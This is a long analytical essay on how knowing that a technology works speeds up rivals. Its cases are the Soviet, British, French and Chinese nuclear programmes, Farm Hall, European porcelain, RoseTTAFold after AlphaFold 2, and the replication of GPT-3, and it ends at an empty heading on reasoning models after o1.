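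The stolen design was valuable because everyone knew that it worked. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which were untested and turned out to be wrong. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet physicists tried until early 1954 to make a practicable weapon from them. Meanwhile, a second group, which included Andrei Sakharov and had not seen the intelligence, came up with the device that the Soviets tested in August 1953. A design is much safer to follow if somebody has already used it successfully, so existence knowledge can add to the value of the other layers.

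### Why the American forecasts were too long

Gordin collected what Americans predicted about the Soviet bomb between Hiroshima and the test.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 10 years |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
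| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |

All of these forecasts put the first Soviet test too late. The CIA made its forecast less than a year before the test, and the date it considered most probable was almost four years after the test. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was one of the few who guessed too early. In December 1945 he guessed two years, but by the following April he had changed his estimate to five.

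Groves was confident that the Soviets would be slow because he had a low opinion of their engineers and secretly held a near-monopoly of uranium. He was right about where they would have trouble. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage, dilapidated industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviets most. But Groves underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome these obstacles. He also seems to have made no allowance for espionage, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did. Although physics was the easier part of building the bomb, the physicists' forecasts were closer because they respected their Soviet colleagues.

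The Americans also knew very little about the Soviet programme, since they had no agents on the ground. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, attributed the public's astonishment to a belief that Soviet work had begun only after the war. RAND's researchers found evidence of earlier work in Russian scientific journals in the Library of Congress. Gordin notes that people who predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb in five years were still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949, and that they often meant different things by having a bomb, from knowing how to make one to holding a stockpile.

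The size of these errors doesn't measure the value of existence knowledge, because every forecaster in the table was writing after Hiroshima and knew that the Soviets had heard the news. The errors came from misjudging spies, uranium and Stalin. The forecasters may have underestimated how strongly the news would push Stalin to commit to building a bomb, but the forecasts aren't enough to isolate that error.

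Kurchatov, by contrast, was too optimistic. He had the American design and first promised a bomb by 1947. But the Soviets had trouble with enrichment, and problems with their first plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year. The test took place in 1949, two years after his original date.

### Why later programmes were no faster

Gordin notes that almost 80 years after 1945, no country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, although all the later builders knew from the start that it was possible. This counts against the idea that knowing something can be done speeds up the work.

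The first five nuclear powers compare as follows. The start dates are those usually given for each government's decision to build, but some are debatable, especially France's.

| Country | Decision to build | First test | Years from decision | Years from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | 2.8 to 3.5 | none |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
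| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.2 |

The low end of the American range counts from Ord's start date, September 1942, and the high end is Gordin's figure of three and a half years. The Soviet figure also depends on the start date, and is almost seven years if counted from Stalin's first directive in 1942.

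One explanation is that skill was missing. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is close to what we have been calling hands-on skill. Skill can't spread around the world the way documents can, so a country that has only documents has to develop the skill again. They even say that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, become uninvented.

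Their evidence comes partly from Los Alamos. In The Independent they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories and looked at how the weapons spread. The book version of the paper, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, says that even the Soviet and British programmes, which began by trying to reproduce an American design, look more like reinvention than copying.

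The argument has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the book version. Relevant skill can come from civilian nuclear power or ordinary military work, and a simpler route to a crude weapon may exist. Earlier programmes also show followers how hard the task is, which is a form of existence knowledge. Britain seems a difficult case for the argument too. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had existence knowledge, direction knowledge, a good part of the recipe in people's memories and at least some of the hands-on skill, yet it still needed 5.7 years. A few returning scientists couldn't bring back the skills of several thousand staff, but something besides a lack of skill must also have delayed Britain.

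Money is the obvious candidate. The Americans spent $1.8 billion in about three years, employed around 125,000 people at the peak, and pursued several routes to bomb material at once so that one failure wouldn't stop them. By Ord's figures, all the theoretical and practical scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the total cost. Most of the rest went on plants and labour that a follower has to pay for again, however much it knows. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Knowing that a bomb is possible provides none of these. Britain and France had far smaller economies than the United States, and China was much poorer.

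Holloway says that the Soviets pursued every path, as the Americans had, because speed mattered more than cost. Direction knowledge could in principle have let them build only one kind of plant, but as in the model, this would have saved them money more than time. Building every kind was also prudent, since Soviet enrichment plants produced nothing usable for a weapon until 1951.

Comparing build times can also understate the effect of existence knowledge, because the news may change which countries try. In the earlier example, the laboratories that started only because of the news valued the prize less than the others did. Nations may be similar. If proof that a bomb works draws in countries that are poorer or less determined than the pioneer, the average follower will be slower even though the news has made each of them quicker than it would otherwise have been. A proper test would compare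 how long France took with how long it would have taken without the news, which cannot be observed.

Build time also starts at the decision to build, so it leaves out any effect of existence knowledge on that decision. The table's last column includes the time before the decision and shows that existence knowledge is far from sufficient by itself. France and China each knew for more than nine years that a bomb was possible before deciding to build one. The Soviet government took two weeks to decide, but it already had a trained team, a growing file of stolen documents and a rival it feared.

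For the Soviet Union we can at least compare the project before and after Hiroshima. The same scientists worked under the same leader, and in July 1945 they already knew most of the physics they knew in September. The scale of the project changed most. If Holloway's estimate is right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb some five to seven years after Hiroshima with the news and the Smyth Report but no spies. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the case where they had the spies but never heard of a successful bomb. That estimate would depend on when Stalin would have committed to the project, since Kurchatov's small laboratory could not have mined the uranium without that commitment. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a demonstration can turn a hesitant project into an enormous one, at least when the demonstration is also a threat. It doesn't show how quickly the Soviets would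 have built a bomb if they had known only that one existed.

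## Knowing that it can be done and knowing which approach works

Soviet spies had supplied the approach to building an atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work. Other cases make it easier to separate knowing that something can be done from knowing which approach works. German physicists learned in 1945 that an atomic bomb worked and had to guess how. French scientists knew for years that hydrogen bombs worked before a foreign contact told them which of their own ideas was right. European potters handled Chinese porcelain for centuries without knowing how to make it. In late 2020, a laboratory in Seattle saw a rival's results together with an outline of its method.

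### Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945, British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, whose most influential scientist was Werner Heisenberg. *A lecture on bomb physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a talk he gave to senior officials in February 1942, which shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. But he didn't think anyone would build one soon. About a year before Hiroshima, a contact in the Foreign Office told him of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked whether that was possible. He answered no "with complete conviction", by his own account in the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents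 and Images).

The news of Hiroshima reached the house shortly before dinner on 6 August 1945. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities, and the group accepted the news only after the official broadcast at nine o'clock. Later that evening he told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had co-discovered fission, that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because he had never believed that anyone could get it pure. He then tried to work it out on the spot and got about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that both his method and his arithmetic were wrong. With the arithmetic corrected, his method gives 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. On 14 August he outlined a proper calculation to his colleagues.

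Heisenberg therefore went about five years without doing the calculation, then did it within eight days of the news. This resembles the decision to start that appears in the simple model. He had skipped the work because he thought the answer would be useless, and the news removed that reason.

Besides reporting the bomb's success, the broadcast gave an idea of the project's cost and workforce, and the men read the newspapers eagerly the next morning. They also knew that an aeroplane had carried the bomb, which ruled out some of the larger estimates of its size. They still had to guess how the Americans had separated the uranium, and they suggested at least three methods on the evening of the broadcast.

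Heisenberg also had most of what he needed for the calculation. In *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, Meyer and Schwarz (2015) argue that the necessary pieces were scattered through the report on reactors he wrote for the German army in the winter of 1939–40, and that he could easily have put them together during the war. They think his crude estimate on 6 August was only a simple way of explaining a bomb to a chemist. Bernstein and Cassidy, however, call it absurd to suppose that he understood more than he told Hahn. Gottstein explains more sympathetically that Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise figure and was relieved to avoid the moral decision he would have faced if a bomb were feasible.

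If Heisenberg had privately known the answer since 1940, the eight days would measure only how long he took to talk about it. The transcripts don't fully settle whether he had. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) notes that the British transcribed only what they thought important, that most of it survives only in English translation, and that people with opposite views of Heisenberg have all found support in it. But he believed he was speaking privately when he said he had never worked it out. According to The New York Review of Books, he had earlier laughed at the idea that the house might contain microphones. The simplest reading is that he had the means to do the calculation and hadn't bothered.

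Doing a calculation is also far from building a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans knew a few general principles but had solved none of the really hard problems. Karl Wirtz, one of the internees, said that Germany had put one man on the separation method he thought the Americans had used, while the Americans might have had ten thousand.

A mistaken belief that something is feasible can have the same effect as knowing that it has been done. Europhysics News (2007) reports that two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, greatly underestimated the uranium that a bomb would need, and that their estimate immediately gave the British project the highest priority. The same article describes the historian Paul Lawrence Rose's argument that Heisenberg overestimated the amount in 1940 and so lowered the priority of the German bomb. Meyer and Schwarz dispute this because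 they think Rose misread the report he relied on. Either way, the British committed themselves years before anybody had a working bomb, partly because Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low.

The German reactor project shows where knowing which approach works would have helped more than knowing only that a reactor was possible. In 1940 the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite as a reactor material and concluded that it was useless, though his apparently pure sample probably contained impurities. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and the Allies kept them from getting much of it. An American reactor that used highly purified graphite ran in December 1942. If the Germans had heard only that a reactor worked, they might have tried harder with heavy water. News that it used graphite would have given them good reason to blame Bothe's sample.

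### The French hydrogen bomb

When France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, everyone in the field already knew that hydrogen bombs worked. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) compares how long each nuclear power took to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
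|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

The Soviet and British intervals would be longer under a stricter definition of a hydrogen bomb. Even so, only France took longer than the United States, which had no example to follow.

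Pierre Billaud directed the French weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966. He writes that his team had many advantages over the Americans of 1948. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used. They understood the reactions, had powerful American computers, and knew roughly how large and heavy the American weapons in Europe were. But this information was so cryptic that they "did not know what to do with it". They still had to find the idea that connected these facts.

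For most of this time few people were looking. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research and preferred weapons it could have sooner. In July 1962 President Charles de Gaulle heard that a test might come in 1970 and remarked that these things take a lot of time. His attitude changed when he realised that China might get there first, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968 at the latest. So the project was more or less idle for years even though France knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built. It became urgent because of a rival's progress, as the Soviet project had after Truman's announcement in 1950.

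In April 1967, fifteen months after de Gaulle's demand, Michel Carayol, a physicist at Limeil, wrote a short note that contained the right idea. Hardly anyone acted on it. Carayol was reserved and didn't promote his work. Luc Dagens, who ran the branch, told Billaud that the idea must work but carried on with two designs of his own. Billaud, by then an adviser in Paris, found the idea strange and greatly regrets not backing it. At a meeting on 4 and 5 September 1967, the new research director, Jean Viard, put Carayol's design and both of Dagens's on the test schedule for the following summer.

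Two weeks later, on 19 September, the French military attaché in London brought brief technical information to Paris. It came from Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s and had approached the attaché at embassy parties. One of the four officials who heard it said at once that it matched Carayol's design. On 21 September the programme switched to that design, and the first test succeeded on 24 August 1968, eleven months later.

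A sensational 1996 French magazine article claimed in its headline that the French had stolen the secret, which Billaud denies. He says Cook made the first move, almost certainly with his government's approval and as part of a bargain over British entry to the Common Market. Cook did not supply the idea, since Carayol had described it in a note five months earlier. Billaud thinks that without the note, his colleagues would have struggled to understand Cook's message and might have suspected a trick. The message gave them confidence in the note, but they still prepared a third device in case the British had misled them.

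Billaud estimates that the tip saved one or two months, because Carayol's design was already on the schedule and early calculations would soon have shown that Dagens's designs were inefficient. This is plausible, but he was not at the meeting on 19 September, and he has a personal stake in this account because Carayol's design built on a proposal of his own. His estimate may also be too low. He suspects that without the tip the French would have tested the principle on a smaller device before attempting a full-sized one. If that extra test had delayed the full-sized one past the summer campaign of 1968, the tip could have saved well over two months.

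The same message would probably have been more useful in early 1966, when the team was still looking for the idea, if anyone had understood it. By September 1967 it could only save the laboratory the time needed to find out which of its three designs to trust. That is still a form of direction knowledge. Carayol's note went unused for five months, which suggests that a laboratory can need such knowledge even when it already has the answer.

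### Porcelain

European potters could examine Chinese porcelain, but its appearance was a poor guide to how to make it. One widely repeated story was that the Chinese ground up shells and buried them for decades. Others reasonably concluded that porcelain contained glass, because it is hard, white and translucent, much like glass. Medici-sponsored workshops in Florence made an imitation based on this idea in the 1570s and 1580s, and French factories made others a century later. These looked good enough to sell, which must have made it easier to continue with the wrong approach.

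Hard porcelain needs a particular white clay, kaolin, mixed with a mineral that melts into it at a very high temperature. By the usual account, the breakthrough came in Saxony, where Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had been studying how minerals behave under extreme heat since the 1690s. Around 1705 Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom the ruler of Saxony was holding captive in the hope that he would make gold, joined the work. They tested one clay after another, and by 1708 Böttger had a hard white porcelain. The factory at Meissen opened in 1710. Europeans had handled porcelain for two centuries without working out how to make it, but succeeded after a few years of well-funded testing with the right approach.

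Later attempts to make porcelain show how much the other layers helped. In 1712 François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit in China, described the methods and materials of Jingdezhen's potters in a long letter, which gave his readers the direction and part of the recipe. But France had no large source of suitable clay until deposits were found near Limoges in the late 1760s, and its royal factory at Sèvres began to produce hard porcelain only after that. By contrast, Claudius du Paquier set up a factory in Vienna in 1718, lured workers away from Meissen, and had hard porcelain within about a year. The workers brought the recipe and the hands-on skill, and they knew where to get the clay.

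### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists spent decades trying to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids. Every two years they compare their methods in a contest called CASP, which uses proteins whose shapes have been measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. The blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes DeepMind's 2018 win as impressive but within the usual range of academic progress, and the 2020 result as very different.

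David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had come second. DeepMind had not yet published a paper or any code, but it gave a short talk at the conference at the start of December 2020. According to Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, the conference presentation disclosed five changes to the usual approach:

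- The network received the sequences of related proteins directly, where earlier systems used statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that helps a network relate distant parts of the chain to one another.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances within the protein, and passed information back and forth between them.
- It adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
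- DeepMind trained the whole system together, using the errors in the final predicted shape.

This is unusually detailed direction knowledge, but Baek and colleagues still had to try many ways of connecting the parts. Their first success was a two-track network that did considerably better than their own earlier system, which had been the best at the contest after AlphaFold 2. They then added a third track that worked on the three-dimensional shape at the same time as the other two, whereas AlphaFold 2 dealt with the shape afterwards. The new system, RoseTTAFold, was taking part in a continuous blind test by 15 May 2021. The team posted a preprint in June and published in *Science* on 15 July, the same day that DeepMind's full paper appeared.

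The laboratory therefore took about six months to come close to DeepMind's performance, working from the outline and without DeepMind's paper. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, says that the team "largely recreated" that performance. The laboratory's own paper is more cautious, describing the accuracy as "approaching" DeepMind's and stating that RoseTTAFold was still not as good on the contest proteins. RoseTTAFold beat every other system evaluated on 69 medium and hard proteins in the blind test, but AlphaFold 2 was not among them.

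Some of the remaining gap may have come from hardware. Limited computer memory forced the team to train on pieces of large proteins and restricted the size of the network. DeepMind reported using several graphics processors for days on a single prediction. For a smaller protein, RoseTTAFold needed a search of about an hour and a half, then about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Baek and colleagues also mention differences in network design and training as possible causes, and a full recipe would have supplied those details.

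Baker said of DeepMind, "Our work is really based on their advances," as quoted by GeekWire. We can't tell how long his lab would have taken if DeepMind had shown its scores without saying anything about its method. The lab might have tried some of the same ideas anyway, since attention was already popular elsewhere in machine learning.

### How far the pattern holds

People who know that something can be done seem to rediscover it quickly when they already have the necessary parts, and slowly when many approaches remain open. Heisenberg already had the physics and needed eight days, while the potters, who had the wrong idea of the material, needed two centuries. Baker's laboratory needed half a year, starting with an advanced system and a list of promising changes it had received.

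This could easily be circular if we judge whether a follower "had the parts" after seeing it succeed. In three of the cases, we can check using evidence that predates the success or the news. Heisenberg wrote his report in 1939–40, Baker's laboratory placed second in the contest before it began to copy DeepMind, and Carayol's note predates Cook's message. The French team's position in 1966 is harder to classify. It had the physics, the computers and capable people, but it lacked the central idea, and nobody could have predicted whether finding that idea would take one year or ten.

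The times also cover different kinds of work. Heisenberg produced a calculation, Baker's laboratory wrote a computer program, and the French built a weapon and shipped it to Polynesia. Building and shipping the weapon account for some of the difference between Heisenberg's eight days and the French team's eleven months.

China doesn't fit the pattern well. Like France, it knew that hydrogen bombs worked and had to find an approach, yet it went from atomic to hydrogen bomb in less than a third of the time. Billaud and Journé note that China had put a lot of effort into the hydrogen bomb from the beginning of its programme. France took 31 months from de Gaulle's demand in January 1966, while China took 32 months from its first atomic test. These starting points aren't equivalent, because both countries had done some earlier work. But the comparison suggests that much of the French delay came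 from a lack of commitment rather than the number of open approaches.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because people remember porcelain for how long it took and RoseTTAFold for how soon it came. People rarely write about a group that heard of a success, tried for two years and gave up. Many other teams at the 2020 contest could hear the same talk, but Baker's became famous because it was the first to get close to DeepMind's result. We can't find out how long the others would have needed, because DeepMind released its paper and code in July 2021 and they no longer had to work out the method themselves.

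The first success can make rediscovery look much faster than it usually is. Suppose twenty groups hear the news and work independently, each with a constant monthly chance of success and an average wait of five years. On average, the first success will come after three months. A historian who looked only at that group would conclude that the news made rediscovery almost immediate, although a typical group needed years.

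A government that wants to know how long a rollback will keep a capability out of everyone's hands should look at the fastest group to match an earlier result, so the famous quick cases are relevant. A laboratory that wants to know how long its own second attempt will take should look at groups like itself, including those that failed. It could estimate this fairly by starting with a list of announcements chosen without regard to what happened next, then tracking every group that tried to match them.

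## Committing to scale: the models that followed GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study that Ben Cottier completed for Rethink Priorities in 2022, comes close to doing this for one AI announcement. Cottier looked for the groups that had matched GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI made public in May 2020, and also studied two that had fallen short.

### What OpenAI showed and what it published

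GPT-3 used a known design but had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer known as Gwern recalls that many people expected such an increase in size to bring diminishing returns, and that most were surprised when it didn't. GPT-3 could also learn many tasks from a few examples or an instruction, with no further training, which Gwern considered a difference in kind from GPT-2. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

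In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a language model's errors fall as its developers add weights, data and computing power. GPT-3 then showed that scaling up much further in line with those formulas produced useful new abilities. This result gave other developers both existence knowledge and direction knowledge, since the approach was mostly to build a bigger model.

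The GPT-3 paper gave other developers part of the method by describing the network, the training procedure and the settings. OpenAI didn't release the weights, the training code or the data set, and it didn't explain the software that had spread the training over many chips. Outsiders could use the model only through an online service.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for about six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users posted examples of the model writing working computer code. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would have given it a lead of about seven months before rivals read the paper.

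### How long the followers took

Cottier surveyed language models up to September 2022. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text in order, used all its weights for every piece of text, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Thirteen models qualified. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3 and two weaker ones chosen for other reasons.

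| Event | Date | Time since GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Naver, a South Korean company, announces HyperClova | May 2021 | 12 months |
| DeepMind announces Gopher | December 2021 | 19 months |
| EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller model | February 2022 | 21 months |
| Meta shares OPT-175B with researchers | May 2022 | 23 months |

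DeepMind overtook OpenAI within seven months with Gopher, which performed better than GPT-3. Outsiders couldn't see this because DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for a year, and the first GPT-3-like model that anyone announced was HyperClova. After a rollback, a government that watched only for announcements could likewise believe that nobody had caught up when somebody had.

Open replication took much longer. Smaller open models appeared within about a year, but no group published a successful replication of GPT-3 itself until Meta did, 23 months after the original. Its model, OPT-175B, had as many weights as GPT-3, and Meta gave those weights to researchers who applied.

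Even 23 months may be too short an estimate of the time it took to replicate GPT-3. Cottier required a replication to have the same design and to score within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B only just passed, scoring about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 tests. Cottier later commented that he probably would not have called it a successful replication if he had started the project then. He was also 90 per cent confident that, as of mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the announcement, nobody could freely download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3.

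Meta spent little of this time building OPT-175B. The work took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. That leaves more than 16 months before the project began. Meta's engineers presumably gained useful experience in those months, and better chips and software became available. But as with the French hydrogen bomb, most of the delay came before the project became urgent.

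### How much the news sped up DeepMind and Google

Those dates show how long followers took after hearing about GPT-3. To find out how much the news sped them up, Cottier had to estimate what they would have done without it.

He first asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, given what they knew just before it came out. He combined three answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Expected arrival after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution |
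|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% | 7.5 months |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 months | 50% | 1 month |
| One researcher's remark | 12 months | 20% | 2.4 months |
| Combined | | | 10.9 months |

For the first row, he extended trends in the computing used for earlier AI systems to see when they reached GPT-3's level. Five versions of the trend gave estimates from 9 to 75 months, and he took a weighted average. The second row adjusts for leading models often using ten times as much computing as the trend predicted. The third comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory who said that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

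Cottier concluded that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights he gave each method. The second method, which he thought came closest to what he wanted to measure, gives only two months on its own, while the first gives more than two years. His interval is also too narrow, because he treated one standard deviation either side of each estimate as a 90 per cent range, which covers only about 68 per cent of a normal distribution. Correcting this widens the interval to roughly 1 to 21 months, and Cottier says it should be wider still because the first two methods use the same data.

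To judge how much GPT-3 sped up other companies, Cottier started from the estimated 11 months by which it came early and adjusted that figure by judgement. He shortened it because Turc hadn't been surprised, and because the trend lines didn't fully reflect how interested the leading laboratories had become in language models since 2018. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans. His result was a speed-up of six months for each company, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months.

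The most direct testimony came from Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, who told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. He didn't specify whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or something DeepMind had heard privately. Irving also said that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, months before the announcement. The seven months therefore leave out DeepMind's earlier work on scaling, and part of the work would have happened without the news.

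Some circumstantial evidence suggests that GPT-3's announcement mattered. Nobody else announced a similar model for a year, although OPT-175B later took less than three months to build. If several labs had been close behind OpenAI, at least one would probably have published sooner. A lab with a similar model might have held it back to add something new, but Cottier thinks that would usually have taken less than six months.

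Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing they needed, but had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. This is about as close as the history of AI comes to a case where followers needed only existence and direction knowledge. Even so, Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with a model called PaLM, while DeepMind took seven. Cottier attributes the difference to Google having paid less attention to scaling. A reasonable guess is that the news saved a well-equipped rival six months, but the evidence would also fit one month or a year.

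### What held the others back

Most groups were not so well equipped. Cottier found that computing was the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. He estimated that computing made up 87 per cent of a typical project's combined spending on computing and salaries, with a 90 per cent interval of 64 to 98. Salaries understate the importance of skill, though, because few people at the time had trained models this large. Only laboratories with teams of ten or more trained them, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which drew on many outside contributors and about €3 million of computing from French research agencies.

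Skill and money can partly replace each other. In Cottier's simple model, the computing for a whole project costs

total cost = K × D × P / U

where P is the rental price of the final training run if the chips worked at full speed, and U is the share of that speed the team actually gets. D is the price the team pays as a fraction of the normal rental price. K is the computing for the whole project, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the computing for the final run.

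For a copy of GPT-3 trained on 2022 chips, P was about $0.8 million. A top laboratory with its own chips might have U = 0.5, D = 0.3 and K = 2, and spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents chips at a discount might have U = 0.3, D = 0.63 and K = 5, and spend about $8.6 million on the same model. Knowledge from an earlier project can reduce K by sparing a team some experiments and failures, but the team still needs chips. Cottier estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a follower about 8 per cent of the total computing.

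Shared software made up for some of the missing skill. In 2019 the chip company Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a program for training language models across many chips. In April 2021 its developers explained how to use thousands of chips at once, a detail OpenAI had left out. Meta, EleutherAI and the developers of BLOOM all built on Megatron-LM. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its own training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner, but Meta, which had more engineers, only two weeks sooner.

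EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked part-time, had plenty of knowledge but too few chips. It set out to replicate GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then offered an exchange. According to Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, CoreWeave would buy the hardware, and EleutherAI would test it and work out what large models needed. In return, EleutherAI could train its model and give it away. But CoreWeave had a limited budget, and chips were scarce.

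Sid Black, the project's lead contributor, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. He later estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only computing power. Cottier thought this overconfident, because the group never had enough computing power to attempt the full-sized model and would probably have run into unforeseen problems. He would say only that the chance of success by February 2022 was above 20 per cent.

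The cost of replicating GPT-3 fell while followers waited. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost Meta only $1.7 million, mainly because Meta had newer chips. With experiments and failed attempts included, the estimated totals are $49 million and $6 million. These figures are rough, with a 90 per cent interval of $15 million to $130 million for OpenAI's total.

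New research also reduced the amount of computing required. The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³
- an equivalent model with a better balance: 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²³

The second line uses DeepMind's March 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a follower who knew this could match GPT-3 with a third of the computing. Later knowledge can therefore reduce the computing needed even for the final training run, and a laboratory that repeats its own work some time after a rollback may need less than it did the first time.

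### How far open models trail closed ones today

Followers have since caught up faster. An open model, one whose weights anyone can download, took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

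For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

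Epoch's figure of four months is not directly comparable with the 23 months that OPT-175B took. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now and how long the followers will need to reach today's leaders. Epoch measures the first, but a laboratory planning a rollback needs the second. Suppose open models have just drawn level when a closed laboratory makes a large advance, and they take eight months to match it. By Epoch's method, the gap grows from almost nothing to eight months, so its average is four. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the real gap as moving in similar cycles, in which a leader jumps ahead and others work out what it did.

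The gap also doesn't isolate the value of knowing that a capability is achievable, because every open developer hears about the closed models, which leaves no comparison group. Other factors both widen and narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Having less computing slows followers down, but they can also hire experienced people, read published methods and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so if a laboratory withdraws a model before outsiders have used it much, followers may need longer than today's gap suggests.

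## Choosing the method: reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

Developers trying to match GPT-3 mostly had to build a bigger model. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Rivals learned roughly what OpenAI had done, but several methods fitted the description, so they had to choose one. Two Chinese companies still matched o1's headline mathematics score 130 days after the announcement.

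### How a model learns to reason

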